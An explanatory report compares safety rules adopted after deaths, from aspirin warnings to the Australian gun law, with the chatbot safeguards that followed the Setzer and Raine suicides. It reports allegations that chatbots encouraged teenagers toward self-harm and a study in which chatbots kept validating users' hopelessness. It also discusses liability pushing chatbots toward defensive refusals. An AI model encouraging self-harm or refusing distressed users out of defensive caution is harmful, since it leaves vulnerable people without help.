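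The historian George Hilton argued in *Eastland: Legacy of the Titanic* (1995) that the extra equipment made an unstable ship capsize. Before the law passed, the manager of a shipping company had warned Congress that the extra weight could overturn some of the shallow ships on the Great Lakes.

Weight high on a ship makes it less stable because it raises the centre of gravity. The rise can be calculated as follows:

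**rise = added weight × its height above the old centre of gravity ÷ new total weight**

According to Hilton, the new boats and rafts weighed about 15 tons. On a hypothetical 2,000-ton ship, 15 tons placed 10 metres above the centre of gravity would raise the centre of gravity by about 7 centimetres. A crowd of 2,500 people weighing 175 tons, standing 5 metres above it, would raise it by about 40 centimetres. The boats and rafts could have made the difference only if the actual ship was already close to capsizing.

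The *Eastland* was probably unstable even before it got more lifeboats. It had nearly capsized with passengers aboard in 1904, and its owners had since added concrete to its decks. Its stability also depended on how much water the crew kept in its ballast tanks. The boats may also have mattered because they allowed the owners to get a licence for 2,570 passengers instead of 2,183. The requirement for more boats had not yet taken effect, so the owners had fitted them partly to carry more people. Whatever tipped the ship over, the disaster shows why a vessel's stability should be checked before adding weight, but it is weak evidence about whether lifeboats save lives on other ships.

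### Acting to avoid blame

The threat of a lawsuit is a safeguard because it gives doctors a reason to be careful, but it can also lead them to do whatever would be easiest to defend in court. For example, a doctor may order an unnecessary scan because they are unlikely to be sued for it but could be sued for missing a rare tumour. Doctors may also avoid difficult patients, as some may have avoided prescribing antidepressants after the boxed warning. AI companies facing lawsuits have a similar reason to make their chatbots avoid difficult subjects.

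David Studdert and colleagues (2005) surveyed 824 doctors in high-risk specialties in Pennsylvania, where malpractice insurance had become very expensive, and 93% admitted to practising defensive medicine. Of those who described their most recent defensive act, 43% said they had ordered scans that were not medically necessary. Of all those surveyed, 42% said they had restricted their practice in the previous three years, for example by giving up risky procedures or avoiding patients with complicated problems.

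Doctors who want protection from lawsuits have a reason to exaggerate how much care they give out of fear of being sued, and a survey cannot show how much they would have given without that fear. In 1994 a congressional research office asked doctors to explain their choices in written cases, without first mentioning malpractice. It estimated that conscious fear of being sued was the main reason for fewer than 8% of diagnostic procedures.

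Studies of what doctors do, rather than what they report, find that the threat of malpractice suits has a modest effect on spending. Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan (1996) compared elderly heart patients in states that had limited malpractice claims with those in other states. The limits cut hospital spending by 5% to 9%, with no substantial effect on deaths or serious complications. Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber (2019) studied the American military health system, in which active-duty soldiers could not sue over their treatment in military hospitals but their families could. Treating patients who could not sue cost about 5% less, and the researchers did not detect worse results for them.

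These results suggest that much defensive medicine is useless, but not that it is harmful. An unnecessary scan exposes a patient to a little radiation and sometimes leads to an unnecessary operation, but patients who received more care in these studies did not clearly do worse. The greater danger may be to people who never get treated because a doctor considers them too risky. Their outcomes would not appear in a study of hospital patients, and Studdert and colleagues did not measure them. Fear of lawsuits may also prevent some careless treatment, so removing that fear altogether could do harm.

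### How the cases compare

| Route | Case | Estimated effect | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution, through fear | Driving instead of flying after September 2001 | About 1,500 to 2,300 extra road deaths | Fairly strong that deaths rose, moderate that substitution was the main cause |
| Substitution, through a rule | Screening of checked baggage | 6% fewer air passengers | Fairly strong for passengers, weak for road deaths |
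| Substitution, through a rule | Reactor shutdowns in Japan | At least 1,280 deaths in 21 cities from higher prices; perhaps 7,710 a year nationally from energy saving | Moderate |
| Substitution, through a rule | Reactor closures in Germany | About 500 to 1,100 deaths a year | Strong that coal use rose, moderate for the number of deaths |
| Substitution, through a product change | New version of OxyContin | Up to 80% of the rise in heroin deaths from 2010 to 2013; no early change in total overdose deaths, then a rise | Fairly strong for heroin, moderate for the later rise |
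| Risk compensation | Car safety rules and seat belts | Too small to cancel the benefit | Strong that belts save lives overall |
| Risk compensation | Child-resistant caps | Perhaps 3,500 extra poisonings a year, but fewer deaths | Weak for the extra poisonings, fairly strong for the fall in deaths |
| New hazard | Reinforced cockpit doors | 150 deaths on one flight | Strong that the door kept the captain out, weak that the doors cost lives overall |
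| New hazard | Extra lifeboats on the *Eastland* | Some unknown part in 844 deaths | Weak |
| Defensive conduct | Doctors' fear of lawsuits | About 5% to 9% more hospital spending | Fairly strong for the cost, weak for harm to patients |

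## Which safety rules adopted after tragedies worked?

Some safeguards adopted after deaths seem to have worked well. Like the antidepressant warnings, the warning about giving children aspirin led parents and doctors to use the medicine much less, but Reye's syndrome, the disease it was meant to prevent, almost disappeared.

### Aspirin and Reye's syndrome

Reye's syndrome is a rare illness that damages a child's brain and liver, usually after flu or chickenpox. *Reye's Syndrome in the United States from 1981 through 1997* (Belay, Bresee and colleagues, 1999) found that 31% of patients with a known outcome died.

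In the early 1980s, up to 70% of American children took aspirin for common fevers, but only about one in 100,000 developed Reye's syndrome each year. Following healthy children until enough fell ill would have required an enormous study, so researchers ran *case-control studies*, which compare people who already have a disease with similar people who do not.

In Arizona, Starko and colleagues (1980), in *Reye's syndrome and salicylate use*, found that all seven patients had taken aspirin or a related drug, compared with eight of 16 other children. In Michigan, Waldman and colleagues, in *Aspirin as a Risk Factor in Reye's Syndrome* (1982), found that 24 of 25 patients had taken aspirin during their viral illness, compared with 34 of 46 children who had similar infections but did not develop the syndrome. The odds ratio is:

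**(24 ÷ 1) ÷ (34 ÷ 12) = 8.5**

Only one patient had not taken aspirin, so this figure is very imprecise. Critics also suggested that parents of a gravely ill child might remember medicines better, or that they had given aspirin because the first symptoms of Reye's syndrome had already appeared.

*New epidemiologic evidence confirming that bias does not explain the aspirin/Reye's syndrome association* (Forsyth, Horwitz, Acampora and colleagues, 1989) tested these objections by matching patients with children whose first illness had been equally severe, and by using a second comparison group to check for differences in memory. Of the patients, 88% had taken aspirin, compared with 17% of the matched children (odds ratio 35, 95% confidence interval 4.2 to 288). The biases tested for could not explain the association. Another analysis found that the risk rose with the dose, according to NEJM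 Clinician (1988).

The government was slow to require warning labels on aspirin. The CDC, the federal public health agency, first cautioned parents and doctors in 1980, and the surgeon general issued an advisory in 1982 (CDC, 1999). According to *Effects of Professional and Media Warnings About the Association Between Aspirin Use* (Soumerai, Ross-Degnan and Kahn, 1992), the health secretary announced a warning label in June 1982 but shelved it that November after the American Academy of Pediatrics asked for stronger evidence. A group of pediatricians financed by the aspirin industry threatened lawsuits, and about half a million pamphlets meant for supermarkets stayed in a warehouse. The label became mandatory in 1986.

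| Period | Reported US cases of Reye's syndrome |
|---|---|
| 1980 | 555 |
| 1984 | 190 |
| 1985–1986 | Just under 100 a year |
| 1987–1993 | No more than 36 a year |
| 1994–1997 | No more than 2 a year |

Cases had fallen a long way before 1986, so the label cannot have caused most of the decline. Soumerai and colleagues attribute more of it to news coverage, which surged in 1982, and to advice from doctors and pharmacists. By 1986, 91% of pediatricians no longer recommended aspirin for children with fever or pain. Parents could switch to acetaminophen (paracetamol), which was just as cheap and easy to buy. Soumerai, who later studied the antidepressant warnings, thought this helped explain why the publicity worked.

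### Was aspirin really the cause?

Some researchers still doubt the link between aspirin and Reye's syndrome. Orlowski, Campbell and Goldstein (1990), in *Reye's syndrome*, examined 49 Australian cases and found that only four patients had taken aspirin or a related drug. Hurwitz and Mortimer (1990), in *A catch in the Reye is awry*, replied that most of these children probably had a different illness. In the Australian study, 85% of patients were aged five or under and cases occurred all year round, whereas American patients were mostly older and fell ill in the flu season. Several inherited metabolic disorders look like Reye's syndrome in young children, and doctors had only recently learned to recognise many of them.

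A later paper by Orlowski and others, *Is aspirin a cause of Reye's syndrome?* (2002), argues that the syndrome also disappeared from countries where children kept taking aspirin, and that a virus may simply have mutated. It also states that nobody had shown that patients had aspirin-type drugs in their blood or urine. But Belay and colleagues report that hospitals found these drugs in the blood of 435 of the 531 patients with recorded tests. A more cautious review, *Aspirin and Reye syndrome* (2007), concluded that the evidence did not establish a cause and that the disease's rise and fall remained unexplained.

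The decline was also smaller than the official counts suggest. The 1980 peak was unusually high compared with earlier totals of about 250 to 550 a year, which depended partly on flu outbreaks. Later counts probably missed cases. *Epidemiology of Reye's syndrome, United States, 1991-1994* (2000) compares the 48 cases reported to CDC in those years with an estimated 284 hospital admissions, or 71 a year. Some of those patients may have had other diseases, but even 71 a year is far below the earlier totals.

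Aspirin could plausibly account for a fall of that size. If the association found by Forsyth and colleagues was causal, the share of cases due to aspirin was:

**88% × (35 − 1) ÷ 35 = 85%**

Ending aspirin use would then have reduced annual cases from 250–550 to roughly 40–80. Better diagnosis and incomplete reporting could explain why the official count fell even lower.

Britain provides another check on whether the warnings worked, because it did not warn against giving children aspirin until June 1986. According to RCPCH, the British paediatricians' professional body, reported cases of Reye's syndrome in the UK and Ireland fell from nearly 100 in 1984 to one in 2002. A disappearing virus could have produced the same decline, but it would have had to fade at about the time of the warnings in both Britain and the United States.

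The warnings therefore probably saved many lives. At a death rate of 31%, 250 to 550 cases a year would mean about 80 to 170 deaths. The industry-funded pediatricians warned that parents would switch to medicines with their own overdose risks. Those risks were real, but aspirin is also dangerous in overdose.

### Tylenol and sealed packages

In autumn 1982, seven people in the Chicago area died after someone put cyanide in capsules of Tylenol, a brand of acetaminophen. Few nonprescription medicines had seals that would reveal tampering, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The 1982 Tylenol Terror Shattered American Consumer Innocence*. On 5 November, less than six weeks after the first death, the FDA required packaging that would show if anyone had opened it.

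Deliberately poisoned capsules killed three more people in 1986 and two in 1991. According to FDA's *Tamper-Evident Packaging Requirements for Over-the-Counter Human Drug Products* (1998), the agency responded in 1989 by requiring a second protective feature on packages of unsealed capsules. In 1998 it required every two-piece hard capsule to be sealed itself.

Two people died in 1991 after taking Sudafed capsules from packages that met the existing standard and showed obvious signs of tampering. A seal protects only people who notice it is broken, and some commenters feared that extra seals would give consumers a false sense of security. The FDA thought the extra confidence was partly justified, but changed the official term from "tamper-resistant" to "tamper-evident" so that people would keep checking. It rejected harder-to-open packaging, partly because elderly and disabled people might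 avoid using the medicine inside.

The FDA claimed that the 1982 rule had significantly reduced the risk of tampering. That is plausible, but nobody knows how many poisonings would have occurred without the rule. Such attacks are too rare for the fall in deaths from seven to three and then two to prove much. Congress had also made tampering a federal crime, and the prospect of prison may have deterred some poisoners. Pharmacy Times' *Changes in the Law Result from OTC Drug Product Tampering* recounts that Stella Nickell, the first person sentenced under that law, received two 90-year terms for killing her husband and a stranger with poisoned Excedrin.

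Still, the packaging only had to save a few people to be worthwhile. The FDA estimated that the 1998 changes would cost $15.5 million, most of it a one-time expense. Preventing two or three deaths would justify that cost, even after inflation, at the $7.9 million per life used in the study of Germany's nuclear closures. The packaging also did not stop anyone from taking a medicine they needed. The FDA refused to ban capsules because a ban could have done so, since some patients swallow capsules more easily than tablets and some drugs are unstable in tablet form.

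### Thalidomide and the 1962 drug law

Thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies worldwide. The United States largely escaped because Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, refused to approve the drug without better tests. But its maker had already given doctors more than 2.5 million tablets for loosely supervised "experimental" use. Seidman's *The Politics of Policy Analysis* reports that about 20,000 Americans took the drug, including at least 624 pregnant women, and that ten babies were born with deformities as a result.

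Congress responded in 1962 with the Kefauver-Harris amendments. Companies had to submit animal results and a testing plan before giving a new drug to people, and generally had to obtain patients' consent. They also had to prove that a drug worked, not just that it was safe. The amendments ended the automatic approval of drugs that the FDA had not objected to within 60 days.

The rules on human testing addressed the way thalidomide had reached American patients, but the requirement to prove effectiveness grew out of Senate hearings on expensive drugs of doubtful value that began in 1959, according to Heritage Foundation's *The Drug Regulation Act (S.2755)*. Thalidomide gave its supporters the political opportunity to pass it. Charles Hooper and David Henderson, quoted in Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, argue that the law did little to prevent another thalidomide and caused more deaths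 than the drug by keeping useful medicines off the market.

Their argument builds on the work of Peltzman, the economist who also studied car safety rules. He used figures from 1948 to 1962 to predict how many new drugs companies would have introduced without the amendments. Companies introduced far fewer, and he attributed the whole difference to the amendments. He estimated that consumers saved about $100 million a year on ineffective drugs but lost $350 million to $450 million because there was less innovation, information and competition.

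The number of new chemical entities (drugs based on compounds not previously sold) fell from 233 in 1957–1961 to 93 in 1962–1966, according to Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*. The FDA replied that the decline had begun before the law and that the number of important new drugs had stayed about the same. It later suggested that scientists had already made the easier discoveries. The economist Stanley Lebergott argued that thalidomide had frightened doctors and companies so badly that innovation would have fallen even if the FDA's staff had "gone fishing".

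Grabowski and colleagues tested these explanations by comparing the United States with Britain, which had also experienced the thalidomide disaster but adopted milder rules. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs discovered per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. Something other than the American law must therefore explain much of the decline, contrary to Peltzman's assumption. But the law seems to have contributed, and they estimated that it multiplied the average cost of a new drug by 1.8 to 2.3.

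Delays could also harm patients. The pharmacologist William Wardell found that many useful drugs reached British patients first. The FDA at first denied any such lag but later retracted some of its denials. It had approved no new cardiovascular drugs between 1968 and 1972. However, American caution also spared patients the eye damage that practolol, a heart medicine critics had wanted, caused in some people. Britain withdrew the drug from general use in the mid-1970s.

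Nobody has reliably compared the deaths that the law prevented with those it caused. Peltzman himself thought it had neither greatly improved safety nor blocked extraordinary advances. His main figures measured consumers' losses in dollars, so they do not show that total harm rose. Mulligan (2022) adds in *Peltzman Revisited* that patients who cannot get an approved treatment may turn to untested ones outside the FDA's control. The testing rules were a sensible response to thalidomide, but the net effect of the whole law remains uncertain.

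### Port Arthur and Australia's gun law

On 28 April 1996 a gunman with semi-automatic rifles killed 35 people at Port Arthur in Tasmania. Within two weeks, Australia's governments agreed to ban most private ownership of such rifles and of semi-automatic and pump-action shotguns. Owners had to register all their guns and show a genuine reason for having them. The authorities bought back and destroyed about 650,000 guns.

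Simon Chapman, a public health researcher who had campaigned for stricter laws, and his colleagues counted 13 shootings with at least five victims killed in the 18 years up to and including Port Arthur. The next came in May 2018. At the earlier rate, Australia would have had about 16 in those 22 years:

**13 ÷ 18 × 22 = 15.9**

Such a long gap is unlikely to be chance, although mass shootings can inspire imitators and so come in clusters. Samara McPhedran and Jeanine Baker, who had ties to shooting organisations, pointed out that New Zealand also went more than a decade after 1997 without a mass shooting, despite weaker gun laws. But a long gap is less surprising in New Zealand because it has far fewer people. In 2019 a gunman with semi-automatic rifles killed 51 people in Christchurch. Such attacks remained possible under Australia's law too, and in December 2025 two gunmen killed 15 people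 at Bondi Beach in Sydney.

The effect on other gun deaths is harder to establish because they were already declining by about 3% a year before the law, enough to lower the rate by about a quarter in ten years. In 2006 Chapman and his colleagues reported that the decline had become at least twice as fast, but the change was not statistically significant for homicides. Baker and McPhedran (2007) found that gun homicides had followed their earlier trend. Wang-Sheng Lee and Sandy Suardi (2010) found little evidence that the law had caused a break in the trends.

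Andrew Leigh and Christine Neill (2010) compared states instead and found that gun suicides fell most where the government had bought back the most guns per person. They found no significant change in deaths by other means, so switching to other methods probably did not cancel the benefit. But Australia has only eight states and territories, which limits what this comparison can show. In a 2016 update, Chapman's group found that suicides and homicides not involving guns had also begun to fall, and concluded that they could not tell whether the law had caused the fall in gun deaths. The evidence that the law worked is therefore fairly good for mass shootings, suggestive for suicides and weak for homicides.

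### What the successes had in common

| Feature | Aspirin warnings | Sealed packages | 1962 drug law | Australian gun law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was the cause known? | Probably | Yes, though not the poisoner | Yes for thalidomide | Yes for mass shootings, less so for other gun deaths |
| Was there a safer substitute? | Yes, acetaminophen | Yes, the same medicine in a sealed package | Sometimes, an older drug | Often, a slower-firing gun |
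| How much benefit did the restricted thing give? | Little that acetaminophen could not | Almost none, since only unsealed packages were banned | Little for thalidomide, a great deal for some later drugs | Some, mainly for farmers and hunters |
| How narrow was the measure? | Children with flu or chickenpox | Most non-prescription medicines, but only their packaging | Every new drug | Mainly rapid-fire guns, plus registration of all guns |
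| Did anyone track the results? | Yes, with national case counts that began before the warnings | Partly, after further deaths | Mostly outside researchers, years later | Yes, with existing death records |
| Apparent result | Large benefit | Probably a small benefit at low cost | Uncertain | Probably fewer mass shootings, with other effects disputed |

The aspirin warning does well on all five features. A child with flu lost almost nothing by taking acetaminophen instead. A depressed teenager deterred from taking antidepressants had no equally easy alternative, and some OxyContin users switched to heroin. The 1962 law was much broader than the aspirin warning. Banning thalidomide deprived patients of only a sedative, but the law delayed every new drug, including some that could have saved lives.

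These comparisons suggest that the five features matter but do not prove it. Four well-known cases are too few to separate the effects of five features, and knowing how a safeguard turned out may influence how someone rates its features. In a fairer test, researchers would rate every safeguard adopted after a fatal accident in one country over, say, ten years, before looking at the results.

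## What safeguards followed deaths linked to AI chatbots?

Most American safeguards for chatbot users in distress came after the deaths of two teenagers, Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, whose parents sued the companies behind the chatbots. AI companies and lawmakers acted before anyone had measured whether talking to a chatbot raises or lowers a person's risk of suicide, whereas the scientists who warned about aspirin had evidence from case-control studies.

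### The Setzer and Raine cases

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking to a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets users chat with invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI in October 2024, alleging that the chatbot had prompted him to kill himself, according to ABA Journal's *Google and chatbot maker settle lawsuit*. She also sued Google, which had rehired Character.AI's two founders.

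In May 2025 a federal judge let most of Garcia's claims proceed. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* notes that the judge declined to decide whether a chatbot's output is speech, which the US Constitution would protect.

The case ended without a trial, and no court decided whether the chatbot had caused Setzer's death. On 7 January 2026 Garcia and the companies agreed to settle, and the court dismissed the suit, allowing 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case for good cause (JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026)). ABC17 News reported that the defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, on terms that were not immediately available.

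Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. He had started using ChatGPT as a study aid in September 2024, according to the law firm Tyson & Mendes's summary of his parents' complaint. His parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged him to harm himself. They sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025 for wrongful death, strict products liability and negligence, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reported.

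OpenAI replied in November that Raine's misuse of ChatGPT had caused his actions (Kang, 2025, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*). The company also cited more than 100 crisis prompts in his conversations, according to Particle News' *OpenAI Disputes Liability in Teen Suicide Case*. If that count is right, ChatGPT was already making crisis referrals, and the dispute is about what else it told him. On the day the lawsuit was filed, OpenAI had conceded in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards could break down in long conversations and that its filters sometimes underestimated how serious a message was.

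The Raines' case is still open. A 2026 order from the Superior Court of California lists it among the ChatGPT cases to be handled together in San Francisco. By July there were about two dozen such suits, and lawyers expected 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). In August Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead the suits, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) described families still waiting to learn whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible.

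### What the companies changed

| Date | Measure | What had happened shortly before |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Character.AI announces reminders that its characters are not people, and an alert after an hour's use | Garcia sued |
| 2 September 2025 | OpenAI publishes a 120-day safety plan | The Raines had sued a week earlier |
| 29 September 2025 | OpenAI introduces parental controls | Garcia and Raine's father testified to a Senate committee on 16 September |
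| 29 October 2025 | Character.AI announces an end to open-ended chat for minors | More families sued, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began an inquiry |
| December 2025 | OpenAI adds rules for how its models treat under-18s | California passed a chatbot law in October |
| January 2026 | OpenAI introduces age prediction | California's law took effect |
| July 2026 | OpenAI sends parents alerts about more kinds of danger | Florida sued OpenAI in June |
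| August 2026 | OpenAI introduces ChatGPT for Teens | About two dozen private suits were pending |

The order of events suggests that public pressure mattered, but it does not prove that each measure was a response to the event beside it. OpenAI announced break reminders on 4 August 2025, three weeks before the Raines sued. It also announced its plan for age prediction on the day of the Senate hearing, four months before introducing the feature.

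The September plan included *rerouting*, in which ChatGPT can pass a conversation to a reasoning model when it detects signs of acute distress. Reasoning models work through a problem before answering. OpenAI said they apply its safety guidelines more consistently, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025).

ChatGPT's parental controls work only if a parent and a teenager link their accounts. The parent can then set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and switch off features such as voice and image generation. If software detects a possible risk of self-harm, trained reviewers look at the case, and OpenAI alerts the parent if the reviewers see signs of acute distress. In July 2026, OpenAI extended the alerts to cases in which it had deactivated a linked teenager's account over violent threats or acts (*Why teens deserve access to safe AI*, 2026).

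The under-18 rules are part of the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave. They direct the models to take more care with young users on subjects such as self-harm, eating disorders and dangerous activities. Under the current version, ChatGPT should not use romantic language with teenagers, encourage them to depend on it emotionally or imply that it has feelings.

These rules protect only users OpenAI recognises as minors, and some children give a false age. OpenAI therefore uses age prediction software to estimate whether an account belongs to a minor, based on evidence such as the stated age, how long the account has existed and the times of day it is used. An adult the software mistakes for a minor can remove the restrictions by proving their age.

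ChatGPT for Teens combines most of these measures. It automatically includes users who say they are 13 to 17 or whom the software estimates to be under 18. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) also describes new parental alerts about eating disorders, warnings before a teenager uploads a sensitive image, and study tools that guide students through a problem instead of giving the answer.

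Character.AI took the simpler and more drastic step of ending open-ended chat for under-18s. It first limited them to two hours a day, then barred them completely by 25 November 2025, ABC7 Bay Area's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025) reported. They could still use other features, such as making videos and stories. The company told its young users it was "deeply sorry" to remove a key feature, but said this was right "given the questions that have been raised" about how teenagers use the technology.

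### How many users are at risk?

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so this was about 1.2 million people. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) put the number at 1.35 million, based on a later total of 900 million weekly users.

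The estimate depends on software that identifies rare conversations among a vast number of ordinary ones, so even a small error rate matters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 out of every million users are really planning suicide and the software finds them all. If it also wrongly flags one in 2,000 of the others, it adds about 500 people:

**1,000 + (999,000 ÷ 2,000) ≈ 1,500, or 0.15% of a million**

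A third of the people flagged would then not be at risk. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) acknowledges this problem and warns that its estimates may change materially. Other people at risk may never mention suicide to ChatGPT. The estimate also cannot show whether any of these conversations helped or harmed the people involved.

OpenAI reported three results for how well its updated GPT-5 model handled self-harm and suicide:

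| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| More than 1,000 difficult test conversations, graded by software | 91% of responses met OpenAI's standards, up from 77% for the previous GPT-5 |
| Real conversations | An estimated 65% fall in responses that did not fully meet the standards |
| 630 responses to difficult conversations, judged by clinicians | 52% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o, an older model |

OpenAI chose the test conversations for their difficulty and graded more than referrals, so ABC7 Bay Area was wrong to conclude from the first result that ChatGPT fails to direct people to crisis helplines 9% of the time. The failure rate in ordinary use is unknown because OpenAI reported only that it fell by 65%, which could mean a drop from 10% to 3.5% or from 0.1% to 0.035%.

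OpenAI used its own standards, which it developed with outside clinicians. The clinicians who judged responses on mental health subjects agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI measured whether responses met the standards but did not report what happened to the users afterwards.

### What the laws require

| Law or bill | Status | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois's AI therapy law | In force since August 2025 | Only licensed professionals may provide therapy. They may use AI for tasks such as record-keeping, but may not let it treat clients by itself |
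| New York's AI companion law | In force since November 2025 | Companies must try to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services. They must also tell users that the chatbot is not human, at the start and every three hours |
| California's companion chatbot law (Senate Bill 243) | In force since January 2026 | Companies must have a published plan for preventing content that encourages suicide, including crisis referrals. They must remind users they know to be minors to take a break every three hours |
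| California's Assembly Bill 1064 | Vetoed in October 2025 | Companies could not have offered companion chatbots to minors if the chatbots might foreseeably encourage self-harm or certain other dangers |
| GUARD Act | Introduced in the US Senate in October 2025 | Companies would have to verify users' ages and keep minors off AI companions |

From July 2027, California's law also requires companies to report each year how many crisis referrals they have issued. These counts won't measure whether the people referred received help.

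Anyone injured by a violation of California's law can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. New York leaves enforcement to its attorney general, who can seek up to $15,000 a day, and Illinois can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Nevada has also restricted AI therapy, and Utah requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are AI.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's companion chatbot law on 13 October 2025 and vetoed Assembly Bill 1064 the same day. He feared the bill was so broad that it might unintentionally ban minors from using companion chatbots altogether. Two weeks later, Character.AI announced that it would ban minors from open-ended chat.

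States have also used older laws against deceiving consumers. In October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI. They allege that the company promised parents a safe product while its chatbot was harming children, and that some of its safeguards were easy to get around. Similar claims are now before courts in nine states, including Florida (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

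### Would less liability make chatbots safer?

In *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem*, law professor Jess Miers and law student Ray Yeh argue that lawsuits and new laws will make chatbots worse at helping people in distress. They say that because no company can prevent every suicide, the threat of lawsuits would lead companies to practice something like defensive medicine. Chatbots would push the 988 crisis line on people who never mentioned suicide, or end the conversation.

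Miers and Yeh think crisis referrals could deepen some users' distress and discourage others from confiding in anyone. They also expect companies to invest less in detecting suicide risk, because a company that engages with more people at risk may face more lawsuits. They suggest that lawmakers consider shielding AI companies from liability and that governments fund better detection.

Miers and Yeh cite a study of more than 1,000 users of Replika, a companion chatbot, as evidence of what users could lose. Thirty of the users said Replika had helped them avoid suicide. Those 30 may be right, but a survey of current users cannot include anyone who died.

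Techdirt's *More Liability Will Make AI Chatbots Worse At Preventing Suicide* compares the proposal to Section 230, the 1996 US law that protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. Before the law passed, a court had exposed a website to greater liability because it moderated users' posts, which gave other sites a reason not to moderate at all. The comparison is imperfect because a chatbot produces its own words rather than hosting other people's.

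Techdirt also overstates what California requires. It predicts that the law will make chatbots send crisis numbers at "any hint of emotional distress", but the law requires a referral when a user expresses thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The law also doesn't make companies liable for every conversation that precedes a death. Companies face a broader threat from ordinary negligence and product liability suits like the Raines', which would remain even if California repealed its law.

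Supporters of these suits think companies will spend too little on safety unless they have to pay for the harm they cause. The Social Media Victims Law Center, which represents some of the families, aims to use product liability to make companies design safer products, according to Tech Justice Law (2026). The Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study* argues that the case against OpenAI could change the whole industry.

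A simplified example with invented numbers shows how both sides could be right. Suppose many distressed users talk to a company's chatbot each year. The company can keep its present safeguards, spend $20 million on better ones, or have the chatbot refuse to discuss distress. Families win $10 million after half of the deaths that follow a conversation about distress, but after only 5% of those that follow a refusal, because a refusal leaves little evidence to show a jury.

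| Company's choice | Deaths | Cost to the company with liability | Cost without liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep present safeguards | 10 | $50 million | $0 |
| Buy better safeguards | 4 | $40 million | $20 million |
| Refuse to discuss distress | 14 | $7 million | $0 |

Without liability, the company has no financial reason to buy better safeguards. Liability makes them cheaper than keeping the present ones, as supporters of the lawsuits expect, but refusing is cheaper still, as Miers and Yeh fear. If refusals cost the company more than $33 million in lost business, however, better safeguards become its cheapest choice under liability.

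Character.AI's conduct fits Miers and Yeh's prediction best. The company removed open-ended chat for every minor, including those who had come to no harm, while several families were suing it. But it also faced an FTC inquiry and bad publicity, so fear of paying damages may not have been the main reason. Miers and Yeh say social media companies have hidden or banned many discussions of suicide under similar pressure.

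OpenAI has mostly done the opposite of what they predict. After the Raines sued, it worked with more than 170 clinicians to improve ChatGPT's responses, and in 2026 it described further work on recognising risks that emerge gradually over a conversation. One response it published as an example of a good answer suggests texting 988 but also invites the user to keep talking. That example does not show how ChatGPT usually responds, but a company trying only to avoid lawsuits probably would not have chosen it.

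The Raines' complaint somewhat supports the view that liability encourages investment. They allege that OpenAI had technology to block requests for copyrighted material, an area in which companies face expensive lawsuits, but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. But OpenAI had other protections against self-harm before the lawsuit, including crisis referrals.

None of this shows what either company would have done without the threat of liability, because publicity, lawsuits and new laws all came at about the same time. The San Francisco cases may produce better evidence, because the families' lawyers can demand internal documents about why OpenAI chose some safeguards and rejected others.

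## Do crisis referrals and refusals help chatbot users in distress?

A crisis referral can prevent a suicide only through a chain of events. The chatbot has to notice that a user is at risk and recommend help, the user has to make contact, and the contact has to lower the risk. The number of people helped is therefore:

**people helped = users at risk × share noticed × share referred × share who make contact × share helped by it**

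Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 users are at risk. A chatbot notices 90% of them and refers 90% of those to a crisis service. Of the people it refers, 10% contact the service, and contact helps 30% of those who make it. The referrals help 243 people. Referring everyone the chatbot noticed would raise that to 270, while doubling the share who make contact would raise it to 486.

Researchers have studied the first two steps the most because they can observe them in a transcript. A transcript rarely shows what someone did after closing the chat.

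### Do chatbots notice distress?

Chatbots usually recognise an explicit statement about suicide but can miss a hint. In *TherapyProbe*, Chandra, Navneet and Zhang (2026) sent 50 direct crisis messages to three open-source mental health chatbots, which gave appropriate crisis resources for 85% to 92% of the messages. All three failed when simulated users revealed suicidal thoughts indirectly over several messages. Often the chatbot kept telling the user that their hopelessness was understandable. Each reply looked kind by itself, but the user grew more hopeless. The simulated users were AI models, and the researchers' software searched for conversations that went wrong, so the test doesn't measure how often these chatbots fail with real people.

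In *DistressBench*, Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026) tested 25 models on 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians wrote the users' messages and decided what a good reply to each should contain. The median model met 82.5% of the criteria for recognising distress, and the weakest met 20.2%. The clinicians agreed less about these criteria than about any others, partly because nobody had settled whether a reply must name the distress openly.

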